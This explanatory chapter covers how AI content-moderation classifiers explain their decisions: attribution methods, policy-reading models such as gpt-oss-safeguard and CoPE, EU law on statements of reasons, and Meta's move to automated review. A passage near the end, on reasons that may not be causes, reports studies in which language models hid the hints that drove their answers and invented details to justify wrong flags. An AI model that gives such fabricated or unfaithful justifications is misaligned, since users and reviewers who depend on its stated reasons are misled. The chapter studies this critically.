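A platform might still try to tell users why its classifier gave a post a high score. This is easy for a linear model like the one in the chess example, because each feature contributes its weight times its value. For neural networks, engineers use post-hoc explanations, which are computed after the model has made its decision. Most give each word a number for how much it raised or lowered the score.

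#### Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, a method that applies Shapley values to a model's features. In game theory, Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. In principle, SHAP adds the words to an empty post one at a time, records how much each word changes the score, and averages each word's changes over every possible order.

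Take "Men are scum" and ignore "are". Suppose the classifier gives 0.05 to a post with neither of the other words, 0.10 with only "men", 0.35 with only "scum" and 0.85 with both. If "men" comes first, it adds 0.05 and "scum" then adds 0.75. If "scum" comes first, it adds 0.30 and "men" then adds 0.50. The averages are 0.275 for "men" and 0.525 for "scum", which together make up the whole rise from 0.05 to 0.85. In general, the value for word $i$ is

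$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all the words, $S$ is any set of words that leaves out $i$, and $f(S)$ is the score when only the words in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$. A post of 20 words has about a million such combinations, so in practice the software estimates the values from a sample.

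In this example most of the score comes from the combination of the two words, because "scum" alone might refer to pond scum. A reader can see from the two numbers that both words mattered, but not that each mattered mainly because of the other.

#### Integrated gradients

Another method uses the network's gradient, which measures how much the score would change if one input changed very slightly. The gradient at the post itself can mislead. If a post is so abusive that its score has already levelled off near 1, small changes make no difference and every word seems irrelevant. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by starting from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a text whose inputs are all zero, and moving in small steps to the actual post $x$. They add up the gradients along the way:

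$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's score and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the post. As with Shapley values, the contributions add up to the difference between the post's score and the baseline's score.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are each provably the only method of their kind to meet certain reasonable requirements, yet they can give different answers. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs. Suppose one input measures how insulting a post is and equals 1, and the other measures how clearly it names a group and equals 3. The output is 1. Integrated gradients, with both baselines at zero, gives all the credit to the insult, while Shapley values give half to each input. The model is fully known, so studying it further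 would not show which answer is right, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference "somewhat subjective".

### What highlighted words reveal and miss

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used both methods on a classifier they made by training RoBERTa, a widely used language model, on 20,000 comments from Jigsaw's Civil Comments data. It classified about 94% of 4,000 test comments correctly, but labeling every comment harmless would have been correct about 92% of the time. The classifier caught 196 of the 316 toxic comments and wrongly flagged 118 harmless ones.

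For a comment that called someone a "more on" and told them to do their "damn job", SHAP put most of the weight on the insulting words. The classifier also flagged a comment that the dataset labels harmless, a sarcastic remark that "Lady" Hillary enjoys looking down on "us poor, deplorable masses". SHAP again traced the score to a few charged words. That explanation is useful to an engineer because it suggests the classifier reacts to vocabulary and misses the speaker's attitude. If the same words turn up in hundreds of mistakes, the engineer knows what kind of training examples to add.

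Highlights were much less informative when a comment's meaning did not depend on particular words. For indirect insults that the classifier missed, the words' contributions were weak and spread out. For one harmless comment that the classifier judged correctly with 99.7% confidence, the most influential words according to integrated gradients included "away", "war", "to" and "firms". It is hard to see how a moderator could use that list. Dhara and Sheth chose their examples by hand and did not measure whether the highlighted words drove the scores, so their comparison of the two methods is only suggestive.

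#### When explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six explanation methods on several kinds of data and found severe disagreement on text. They looked at the eleven words that each method ranked highest for a classifier that sorts news by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words held the same position in both rankings. This test is strict, since a word ranked one place lower counts as a disagreement, but the methods often chose different words as well.

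The team also showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. A company could therefore pick the method that makes its decisions look most sensible, perhaps without intending to deceive.

Explanation methods also disagree about hate speech classifiers. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured how similarly four methods ranked the words in a post, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The two methods that agreed most scored about 0.45, which means they put roughly 72% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. LIME is a popular method that hides words at random and fits a simple model to the changes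 in score. Its rankings had almost no relation to the others, partly because it rates whole words while the other methods rate fragments of words.

Qureshi and colleagues then trained classifiers whose explanations matched the words that annotators had highlighted. On English posts, the classifier trained with the attention method matched people's highlights best. But deleting the highlighted words lowered the confidence of the classifier trained with integrated gradients most. The explanation that looks right to people is thus not necessarily the one that best identifies what the classifier used.

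Agreement between attribution methods doesn't show that their rankings are correct. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared three methods' rankings of a language model's internal features with the measured effects of altering those features. The methods agreed moderately to strongly with one another but poorly with the measured effects. This result may not apply to words in a post, since the study tested features inside a model.

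The most direct check is to change a word and score the post again, as Jigsaw's researchers did with identity terms. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that this can mislead if the edited text is so unnatural that it is unlike anything in the network's training data. Replacing "gay" with "tall" in "I am a gay man" avoids that problem, and the result is easy for a user to understand.

### Cause, rule and justification

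Even a perfect list of words would cover only part of what a user wants to know. Someone who asks "Why did you remove my post?" may be asking what caused the high score, which rule the post broke, or what justifies that rule. For the chess joke, the causes include the words "kill" and "you", the labels on similar jokes and, in a neural network, the seed. The rule is "Do not threaten other people with violence". To justify it, the platform would have to explain why it bans threats and why it treats a joke to a grandfather as one.

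A list of influential words gives at most some of the causes of a classifier's decision, and these may be of little use to the user. For the Brazilian breast cancer post, an explanation that highlighted the nipples would have been accurate, since the classifier had detected them. But it would not have told the user that the rule had an exception for health posts, which the user needed to know to appeal.

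Each answer also allows a different objection. A user who knows the cause can say that the software misread the post. One who knows the rule can say that it doesn't cover jokes, and one who knows the justification can argue that the platform should change the rule. Retraining the classifier with another seed may change the causes of a score, but it doesn't change the rule or its justification. So a platform can give a sound reason for a removal despite predictive multiplicity, as long as someone has checked the post against the rule.

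Explaining the stereotype a post implies also seems to help reviewers more than naming the group it targets. In *BIASX* (2023), Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues asked 454 people to moderate 30 posts. Participants who saw only the name of the targeted group took about four seconds longer per post and were no more accurate. Those who read an expert's short explanation of the implied stereotype were 7.2 percentage points more accurate on subtly toxic posts than people with no help.

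### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks companies should not rely on post-hoc explanations for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that such an explanation can't be fully faithful. If it matched the original model in every case, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them. She recommends models that people can read from the start, such as short lists of rules or points. Lundberg and Lee partly agree, writing that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

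Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or number of previous convictions. Predictive multiplicity supports her view, because if a problem has many equally accurate models, there is a good chance that at least one is simple.

The usual reply is that interpretable models work less well on language, because a word's meaning depends on its neighbours. "Dogs are welcome, immigrants are not" and "Immigrants are welcome, dogs are not" contain exactly the same words, so a model that adds up a weight for each word must give them the same score, although only the first calls for excluding people. Adding pairs of neighbouring words barely helps, because the sentences share all their pairs except "welcome immigrants" and "welcome dogs". The model would need three-word phrases such as "immigrants are not", and the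 list of these would soon be too long for anyone to read. In their review of the field, Fasching and Lelkes report that early systems based on keywords and fixed patterns missed most hate speech in real-world data. Lundberg and Lee observe more generally that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret.

This reply is a strong objection to using a readable model for everything, but a platform could let a short list of precise patterns remove posts automatically and use a neural network only to choose posts for human review. It could then state exactly why each automatic removal happened, though reviewers would have more work. Another compromise is a checklist, as in *xList-Hate* (2026). A program answers questions such as "Does the post name a protected group?" and "Does it call for excluding them?", and a simple rule combines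 the answers. How the program reaches each answer may remain obscure, but the user can see which answer was decisive and dispute it.

A model whose weights anyone can read still has implicit norms. All the weights in the hypothetical chess classifier were readable, and it still removed the joke once annotators had labelled similar jokes as threats. The competing models that gave 44% of defendants conflicting predictions were also linear, so one of those defendants could have received exact explanations of opposite predictions from two models.

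## Classifiers that read a written policy

The moderation system that Markov and colleagues built at OpenAI scored every text separately on five categories, such as hate and self-harm, and on three especially severe subcategories. Under OpenAI's written definitions of these categories, it was acceptable, for example, to quote someone's hateful remark in order to comment on it. Only people read the definitions, however. The classifier had to infer the standard from labelled texts, so changing a definition meant relabelling examples and retraining the classifier.

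Markov and colleagues acknowledged "a range of normative and subjective decisions" behind OpenAI's system. They had fitted its categories to data largely from a US context, and they warned that majority votes among annotators could mute the opinions of marginalised groups. When they compared the system with Perspective, each was better at finding content that met its own developer's definition, whether OpenAI's definition of hateful content or Jigsaw's definition of toxic comments.

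A policy-conditioned classifier is a language model that receives a written policy along with each post and judges the post against it. A platform can change its standard by editing the policy. If the policy controls the decisions, anyone who reads it can see which values the platform enforces.

### Two ways to build one

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models that anyone can download. A developer supplies a policy and a text, and the model writes out its reasoning and then a verdict. OpenAI made the models by further training its general gpt-oss models, but gives more detail about how it trained their internal predecessor, Safety Reasoner. That model labelled content under various policies and received a reward when its verdict matched that of human experts. The experts' way of interpreting rules therefore shapes the verdicts, even though it isn't written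 in any policy.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria for violating and acceptable content, and four to six short examples near the boundary. It advises against words such as "generally" and asks the writer to specify which rule takes precedence if two conflict. Early testing suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best.

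The hardest test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. The larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 32.5% for the general model it was built from. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies. With ten policies, for example, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each, independently, would be right on all ten for only about 46% of texts. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy per policy is unknown.

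OpenAI acknowledges that an ordinary classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than one that reasons from a written policy. Reasoning also takes a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's recent launches. In areas such as biology and self-harm, the company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner examines. Safety Reasoner doesn't apply the written policy to texts that these classifiers miss.

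In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) built a much cheaper model that returns a single character, 0 or 1, in under a fifth of a second and gives no reasons. They were mainly concerned that a model might classify posts without using the policy. If every policy in the training data bans slurs, for instance, a model can score well just by flagging slurs. They therefore paired the same posts with policies that required opposite answers, so that a model could get every case right only by using the text of the policy. For each of seven areas, such as hate speech and drug sales, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser ones. In some areas they also made small edits, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups.

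This method needs policies with one clear answer for each post, and a great many labels. The team produced both with a procedure it calls binocular labelling:

1. They wrote a policy and had a language model reword it without changing its meaning.
2. A labelling tool based on GPT-4 labelled the same posts under both wordings.
3. People reviewed only the posts that had received two different labels, corrected the labels and clarified the policy.
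4. They repeated this until the two sets of labels agreed closely.

The procedure saves a lot of work, but it can't catch a mistake that the tool makes under both wordings. If the tool wrongly treated "queer" as a slur both times, nobody would review the label, and CoPE would learn the mistake. The team held back part of the same data for testing, so most of its tests would count the mistake as correct. The table gives F1 scores for CoPE and for GPT-4o, a far larger general model.

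| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, team's own data | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, outside data | 84% | 84% |
| Toxicity | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

CoPE's lead in detecting hate speech disappears on the outside data. It still matches GPT-4o at about 1% of the size, which is impressive, but this result gives little support to the claim that developers can use CoPE "without relying on predefined value judgments". The team tested it only in English and did not audit it for fairness.

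The team also left out policies that require guessing an author's intentions, because people's guesses would differ too much. A platform that wants to ban only serious threats would have to define seriousness by what appears in the text.

### One post under two policies

Take the chess post again: "I'm going to kill you at chess on Saturday, Grandad." These two invented policies differ by one clause.

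| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule V1 | Flag any statement that the writer will kill or injure someone, whatever its tone. | The same |
| Rule V2 | None | Exception: allow statements in which "kill" clearly means winning a game. |
| Expected verdict | Violates V1 | Acceptable under V2 |

This change takes one sentence in a written policy. With an ordinary classifier, it required new labels for similar jokes, and the user could not have known about it. A user who receives Policy A can object that it bans jokes, or argue that a promise to win at chess isn't a statement about killing anyone.

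Policy B still leaves many cases undecided. "If you beat me at chess again, I'll kill you" mentions a game, but "kill" doesn't mean winning it. The model has to decide whether this is a threat or an exaggeration, and the word "clearly" helps little. The policy's author could add the sentence as an example of a violation, but the model might then flag other exaggerations about games. "I'll kill you if you tell Mum about her party" also remains a violation, because the author thought only of games.

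### When the wording changes and the verdict doesn't

The example assumes that the model follows the clause. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested this on the model described in *LPG* (2026), which checks content against a numbered list of rules. The test reversed the rule that a text had violated, so that it permitted the same thing, and left everything else unchanged. The verdict changed in 7.1% of cases, so a platform could permit something in its policy and find that the model still usually flagged it.

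*LPG* attributes such failures in other models to processing the policy superficially and relying on ideas of safety learned in earlier training. Majumdar and colleagues found something similar when they gave Bluesky's policy to Llama Guard, which Meta had trained to enforce its own list of harms. Llama Guard's F1 score on random posts was 0.24, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44 with the same policy, so training it to enforce Meta's values had apparently made it worse at enforcing Bluesky's.

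Image models have the same weakness. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that many can spot risky images but don't consistently revise a decision when the policy changes. One remedy is to train on policy changes, as CoPE does. *AdaGuard* (2026) does this by changing a permission, threshold or exception while keeping the case the same.

Rules also interact, as they did in the Brazilian breast cancer case, where an exception for health posts should have overridden the ban on nipples. For *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke platform policies into 93 small rules and asked ten models how the rules in each policy relate, for instance whether one overrides another. The best model scored 64.8 out of 100. The models also had to recognise when a case lacked the information needed for a decision, such as whether a picture had a medical purpose, and the best score on that task was 64.5.

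### Instructions or past decisions

A platform can also show the model how it decided earlier cases. Majumdar and colleagues compared the two approaches using ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 Bluesky posts. It contains the 1,000 random posts mentioned earlier, 1,000 that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resemble the labelled ones, and 1,000 from verified organisations. The researchers judged every post themselves.

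Their written policy had about 3,000 words and combined definitions of the labels, Bluesky's stated principles and detailed rules. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the team used the vendor Hive's rules for the labels that Hive's scores control. The policy lets people read and criticise standards that are normally hidden behind a score. Models that received only the definitions flagged far too many posts. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 scores by up to 25%.

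In the other approach, the models saw ten typical past decisions for each label. The best model, Gemini 3.5, did almost equally well with examples (an F1 of 0.59) and instructions (0.60), but examples cost 2.7 times as much, and 32 times as much for GPT-5.6. Past decisions also include mistakes. The researchers judged 16% of the posts Bluesky had labelled harmful to be acceptable.

Two models can apply the same policy differently. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually chose the same label, but when they disagreed they tended to cite different rules. For example, Gemma labelled a crude insult involving Christ intolerant, while Qwen labelled it only rude. When Gemma labelled a post rude and Qwen labelled it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions. Two of the researchers judged which model had decided better, and they barely agreed with each other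 (0.27, where 0 is chance). A platform that switches models may therefore change the standard it applies even if its written policy stays the same.

#### Fast models

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tests two models, Jev and Laya, that take written rules as input but return only a choice or a probability. Two of its five datasets include rules. One contains pairs of Reddit comments in which one comment breaks a community's rule and the other does not. The other dataset contains 3,302 test sentences to check against 41 categories in Facebook's hate speech policy. The models had to name the broken rule or answer that there was none. The table shows how often Jev was exactly right.

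| Information supplied | Six large Reddit communities | Reddit test set | Facebook's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 52.7% | 48.4% | 29.4% |
| Written rules and five similar past decisions | 65.1% | 53.6% | 51.6% |

The rules alone helped very little on the Reddit pairs, where always answering "no rules broken" would score 50%. Given only Facebook's rules, Jev flagged 98% of the violating sentences but named the right rule for only 28% of them. The published figures imply that it flagged about two-thirds of the acceptable sentences. Laya flagged nearly every sentence.

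Mazzoni and Failla then removed Facebook's rules and replaced the rule names in the past decisions with meaningless codes. Jev was exactly right 52.5% of the time, slightly more often than with both the rules and the decisions. This comparison favours the coded version, because Jev had to choose only among the rules that appeared in the five decisions. Jev also named the right rule for fewer of the violating sentences, 41% against 54%. Even so, the past decisions evidently conveyed much of the standard without any written policy. A platform that publishes its rules but not its examples would withhold an important part of what determines the verdicts.

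Jev also gives a confidence score, which could help a platform decide which posts to send to reviewers. On a text version of ModerationBench, with past decisions supplied, the score was at least 0.8 for 72% of posts, and Jev's decisions on those posts were right 94% of the time. On the Reddit test set, only 68% of decisions with scores that high were right, so the same cut-off would give a platform very different error rates depending on the posts.

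### Defensible decisions

Most of these tests count a model as wrong when it disagrees with a human label. O'Herlihy and Català (2026) argue in *Escaping the Agreement Trap* that this is a mistake when a rule permits more than one answer. Suppose a community bans "low-effort comments" and someone replies, "Same here, great film." The rule supports either removing or keeping the comment, but if a moderator removed it and the model keeps it, the usual test records an error.

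O'Herlihy and Català, who work at Reddit, propose judging a decision by whether it follows from the rules. A second language model, the auditor, receives the comment, the rules, relevant precedents and the proposed decision. It sets out an argument, cites a rule and checks whether the opposite decision would also be possible. It then rates the decision as robustly defensible, plausibly defensible or indefensible. The defensibility index is the share of decisions in the first two groups, and the ambiguity index is the share for which the opposite decision was also possible.

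They applied this to more than 193,000 decisions a model had made about Reddit content. The table covers the two main samples, and the second has more disputed cases.

| Measure | Random sample | Sample with more disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with moderators (F1) | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Missed removals that were defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |

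The scores in the first two rows are far apart, but they measure different things. The defensibility index gives credit for correctly leaving a comment up, and F1 does not. If moderators removed 100 of 1,000 comments and a model removed none, its F1 score would be zero, but its defensibility index would be at least 90% as long as the other 900 approvals were defensible. The last row is better evidence for the argument. When the model kept a comment that a moderator had removed, the auditor found support for keeping it about four times out of five.

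In a second experiment, O'Herlihy and Català audited 37,286 decisions from the community r/AskReddit three times, changing only how much of the rules the auditor received. With the rules' titles alone, 18.2% of decisions were ambiguous. Short descriptions cut this to 8.8%, and the full text, with examples and exceptions, to 7.4%. Among removals, the ambiguous share fell from 32.0% to 10.2%. So a user who receives only a rule's title will often be unable to tell whether the rule required a removal or only allowed it.

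#### Who audits the auditor?

One objection is that the index measures the auditor's opinions. O'Herlihy and Català reply that an auditor biased towards the first model would have produced a low defensibility index, but such a bias would surely raise it. Their other evidence is better. The r/AskReddit results changed with the rules although the auditor stayed the same, and 121 people who rated 30 cases agreed with the auditor fairly well (a correlation of 0.66). However, the auditor's verdicts can be unstable. It judged 100 cases 1,000 times each. Half the cases were chosen because its verdicts on them were prone to change. In 44 of the 100, it called the decision indefensible in more than 10% but less than 90% of the runs.

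The index can also miss unfairness. Suppose a platform bans "uncivil" comments, and its classifier removes friendly insults between drag queens but leaves up similar ones between football fans. Each decision may be defensible because the rule is vague enough to allow either. The platform could score 100% while treating the two groups differently, so it would still need to compare error rates between them.

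Some moderators removed comments for violating unwritten norms. The auditor can reveal that such a norm is missing from the rules, but the community has to decide whether to write it down or stop enforcing it.

O'Herlihy and Català suggest automating decisions only in communities where at least 90% of them are defensible and at most 15% are ambiguous. In their data, this rule covers 78.6% of decisions and lowers the share of indefensible ones from 5.66% to 2.72%, a drop of about half, although the paper reports 64.9%. At the time of writing, Reddit had not used the method in live moderation.

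### Reasons that may not be causes

A classifier that reads a written policy can also produce explanations in sentences, which are easier to dispute than highlighted words. OpenAI's guide gives the example "Content compares a protected class to animals, which is dehumanizing", along with the numbers of the relevant rules. The post's author can check whether the post makes that comparison and whether the rules forbid it.

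A classifier's stated reason may be correct without having caused its decision. The LPG model, for example, cited the correct rule 91% to 95% of the time but rarely changed its verdict when that rule was reversed. In OpenAI's template, the model writes the verdict before the short reason, so that reason can't have produced the verdict. The longer reasoning that comes first may have produced the verdict, but OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy supplied.

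*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which planted hints changed language models' answers, but the models often didn't mention the hints in their reasoning. There is less evidence from moderation, but it suggests a similar problem. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), people rated explanations of why texts were hate speech. When the system had wrongly flagged a text, the explanation tended to add details to justify the flag, and raters noticed that some explanations exaggerated the toxicity. The explanations could still be fluent, so fluent writing doesn't show that the reason is sound.

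*Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) gives an example in which a Llama model called a post toxic and, when asked for further reasons, added "victim blaming", which was not in its first justification. The new reason might be a fair criticism of the post, but nothing indicates that it influenced the original classification.

As with highlighted words, the best way to check a stated reason is to change the supposed cause and see whether the verdict changes. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) includes a measure of whether the words an explanation quotes affect the verdict. A platform could test a cited rule in the same way, by deleting it from the policy and running the model again. If the verdict stays the same and no other rule covers the post, the cited rule was probably not the real reason.

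According to OpenAI's guide, asking the model for reasons makes it reason more carefully. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), however, written reasoning did not always improve decisions. Turning it on raised the Nemotron model's F1 score from 0.72 to 0.83 under a policy for a game, but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 under one for film.

A human reviewer who agrees with the model's stated reason can still make it the reason for the removal, even if something else caused the model's verdict. If no human reviews the decision, the user has a plausible explanation but no assurance that the platform's system relied on it.

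### Who controls the policy text

A written policy makes many choices explicit, such as which groups it protects, which exceptions it allows and which rule takes priority when two conflict. It can also state how to weigh different kinds of mistakes. OpenAI's sample spam policy lowers the severity by one level when a case is unclear, which lets more spam through in order to block fewer legitimate messages. In an ordinary classifier, that choice would be implicit in the threshold.

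However, the text in the prompt may differ from the rules users can read. Majumdar and colleagues count 26,298 words in Meta's policies, while OpenAI's guide suggests compressing each policy in a long set to 300–600 tokens, or roughly 225 to 450 words. Whoever shortens the rules decides which exceptions to keep. Someone who has to cut a nudity policy to one page might drop an exception for breast cancer awareness.

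A language model can also write the policy. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the web and drafts moderation rules from a short description of the subject. In several areas, its drafts worked about as well as sections written by human experts. This gives a small platform a convenient way to start, but its moderation standard then depends on which websites the search finds and how the model summarises them.

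A classifier that can be changed at little cost by editing its written policy helps communities that could never afford to train their own. As Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge, it also helps governments that want to suppress speech, because a model that accurately applies any policy will apply a repressive one.

Frequent policy changes also make decisions harder to contest. OpenAI often launches a product with strict policies and relaxes them as it learns more about the risks. This is sensible, but a text the system blocks in the first week may be acceptable in the third. A user disputing the first decision would need the policy and examples that were in the prompt that day, and a platform reproducing it would also have to keep the same version of the model.

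## Asking for reasons: European law and Meta's 2026 election disputes

In the European Union, a platform that restricts somebody's post must explain why. The duty comes from the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law that has applied in full since February 2024. It covers removing a post, hiding it or showing it to fewer people, as well as suspending accounts and withholding payments. It applies even if the post was legal and broke only the platform's own rules.

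Article 17 of the Act requires a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. Under Article 20, the user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Software may remove the post without human involvement, but qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, which may not be made "solely on the basis of automated means". A user who is still dissatisfied can take the case to an independent dispute settlement body under Article 21, free or for a nominal fee. Unlike the Oversight Board, these bodies can't force a platform to restore a post. The user can also go to court at any stage. Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21 but must still give reasons.

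### One statement, three possible causes

Suppose a platform removes the chess post, "I'm going to kill you at chess on Saturday, Grandad", and the user lives in Ireland. This invented statement of reasons covers everything on Article 17's list.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Post removed throughout the EU, permanently |
| Origin of the decision | The platform's own checks, with no report from a user |
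| Facts | The writer tells another person "I'm going to kill you" |
| Automation | Software found the post and made the decision |
| Rule | "Do not threaten other people with violence" |
| Explanation | The post announces violence against a person |
| Ways to object | Complaint to the platform, dispute settlement body, court |

Three versions of the invented chess classifier could have led to this removal. Each reflects a different design choice and gives the user a different objection.

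| What the designers did | Score | Threshold | The user's best objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated a missed threat as four times as bad as a wrongful removal | 0.27 | 0.2 | The platform cares too little about wrongful removals |
| Told annotators to ignore tone | 0.75 | 0.5 | Nothing in the rule makes a joke a threat |
| Deleted the list of game words | 0.82 | 0.5 | The software can't detect what makes this a joke |

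The platform would send the same statement in all three cases. Article 17 requires information on the use of automated means but doesn't mention features, weights or thresholds. It also requires the statement to be as precise as reasonably possible, so that the user can object effectively. A court could read that as a duty to disclose more, though a platform can argue that naming the rule is enough.

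Naming the rule is often enough to correct a plain error. The chess player can reply that chess is a game, and the reviewer will probably restore the post. But the reviewer may work from the same instructions as the annotators. If those instructions are to ignore tone, the reviewer will uphold the removal, and the user still won't know the instruction exists.

### What the public database shows

Platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, analysed 156 million statements from the database's first two months. Platforms reported that software had both detected and made the decision on most of the rule-breaking content. X, formerly Twitter, reported using no automation. TikTok made more than 350 times as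 many decisions per user as X. It may have been much stricter or had more to remove, or the two companies may have counted differently.

In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) checked 353 million records from the eight largest social networks against the companies' own transparency reports. Many of the records were inconsistent, and X's were the worst. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) blame part of the problem on the database's structure, which leaves platforms a lot of freedom in how they report.

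The database doesn't contain the posts, so even perfect records would not show whether the decisions were right. A researcher can count how many removals a platform attributes to its hate speech rule, but can't check how many of the removed posts were counter-speech or used reclaimed slurs. Researchers could audit Perspective, by contrast, because anyone could send it a sentence and read the score.

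Complaints give some indication of how often platforms make mistakes. The European Commission reported in early 2026 that platforms had reversed nearly 50 million decisions, about 30% of those that users had challenged through internal complaints. As with the Arabic appeals, the error rate among all restrictions may be lower. The figure also includes only the mistakes that platforms recognise under their own rules. If a user complains that the rule itself is unfair, the platform will reject the complaint and the removal will count as correct.

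Dispute settlement bodies are more independent but handle far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed roughly 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, compared with tens of millions of internal complaints. They overturned about half of the platforms' decisions in the cases they closed. Most users presumably don't know these bodies exist or don't think a post is worth the trouble.

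### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

A right to human review matters more when a company is replacing its reviewers. In March 2026, Meta said it would introduce more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules. By June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026). For some types of violation, Meta aims to automate at least 90% by the end of the year. This change affects who checks the software's decisions, whereas Meta's 2025 changes raised the confidence its software needed to remove a post.

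Meta defends the change by saying that, in tests, the new systems make on average 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises Guardian interviews in which employees said the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often remove posts that should stay up. Some teams have only half to two-thirds of their former staff, and one employee said it had become much harder for users to reach anyone who could fix a mistake.

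Meta and its employees could both be right. Suppose English accounts for 90% of decisions and human reviewers are wrong 10% of the time in every language. If the models are wrong 8% of the time in English and 15% of the time in other languages, their average error rate is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 15% = 8.7%, 13% lower than the human rate. But people who write in the other languages would face 50% more mistakes than they did with human reviewers.

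#### What counts as a mistake

A model can't beat human reviewers if those reviewers' own decisions are the standard, so Meta must have compared both with some other set of answers. If it used graders, as it does for its published precision figures, a mistake is a decision that conflicts with the graders' reading of Meta's policy.

By that standard, a model could have a perfect record while enforcing the unequal nudity rules that the Oversight Board criticised. The result also depends on which reviewers Meta used for comparison, because a hurried contractor working in an unfamiliar dialect is much easier to outperform than an experienced native speaker.

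A simple count also gives every mistake the same weight, whether it hides one comment or destroys a business. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband and had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused with the message "You cannot request another review of this decision."

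Portugal is in the EU, so that message was misleading at best. Hanson could still have gone to a dispute settlement body or a court. Constantin describes the appeal as automated, and if no staff supervised it, it also fell short of Article 20. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts replied that older tools had banned all five accounts that the New York Times raised with the company. If so, the five cases are not evidence against the language models. But Meta was still using the older tools to ban people, and the 13% figure can't be used to defend those tools because it compares the language models with people.

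Naming the rule may also give a user too little information to dispute a ban. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that celebrates the end of slavery in the United States, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She needed to know which posts Meta meant and when they had appeared. She sent identity documents and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times got involved.

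### The Brazilian election case

Brazil's electoral court had more power than any of these users and still struggled to get reasons from Meta. On 25 October 2026, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva faced Flávio Bolsonaro in the second round of the presidential election. Two weeks earlier, Lula's coalition had complained to the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) that Meta was favouring Bolsonaro. RedeTV!'s *Coligação de Lula aciona o TSE contra a Meta por tratamento desigual* (2026) reports that the campaign accused Meta of restricting the reach of its official posts. The campaign also accused Meta of setting unequal limits on Meta's AI tools.

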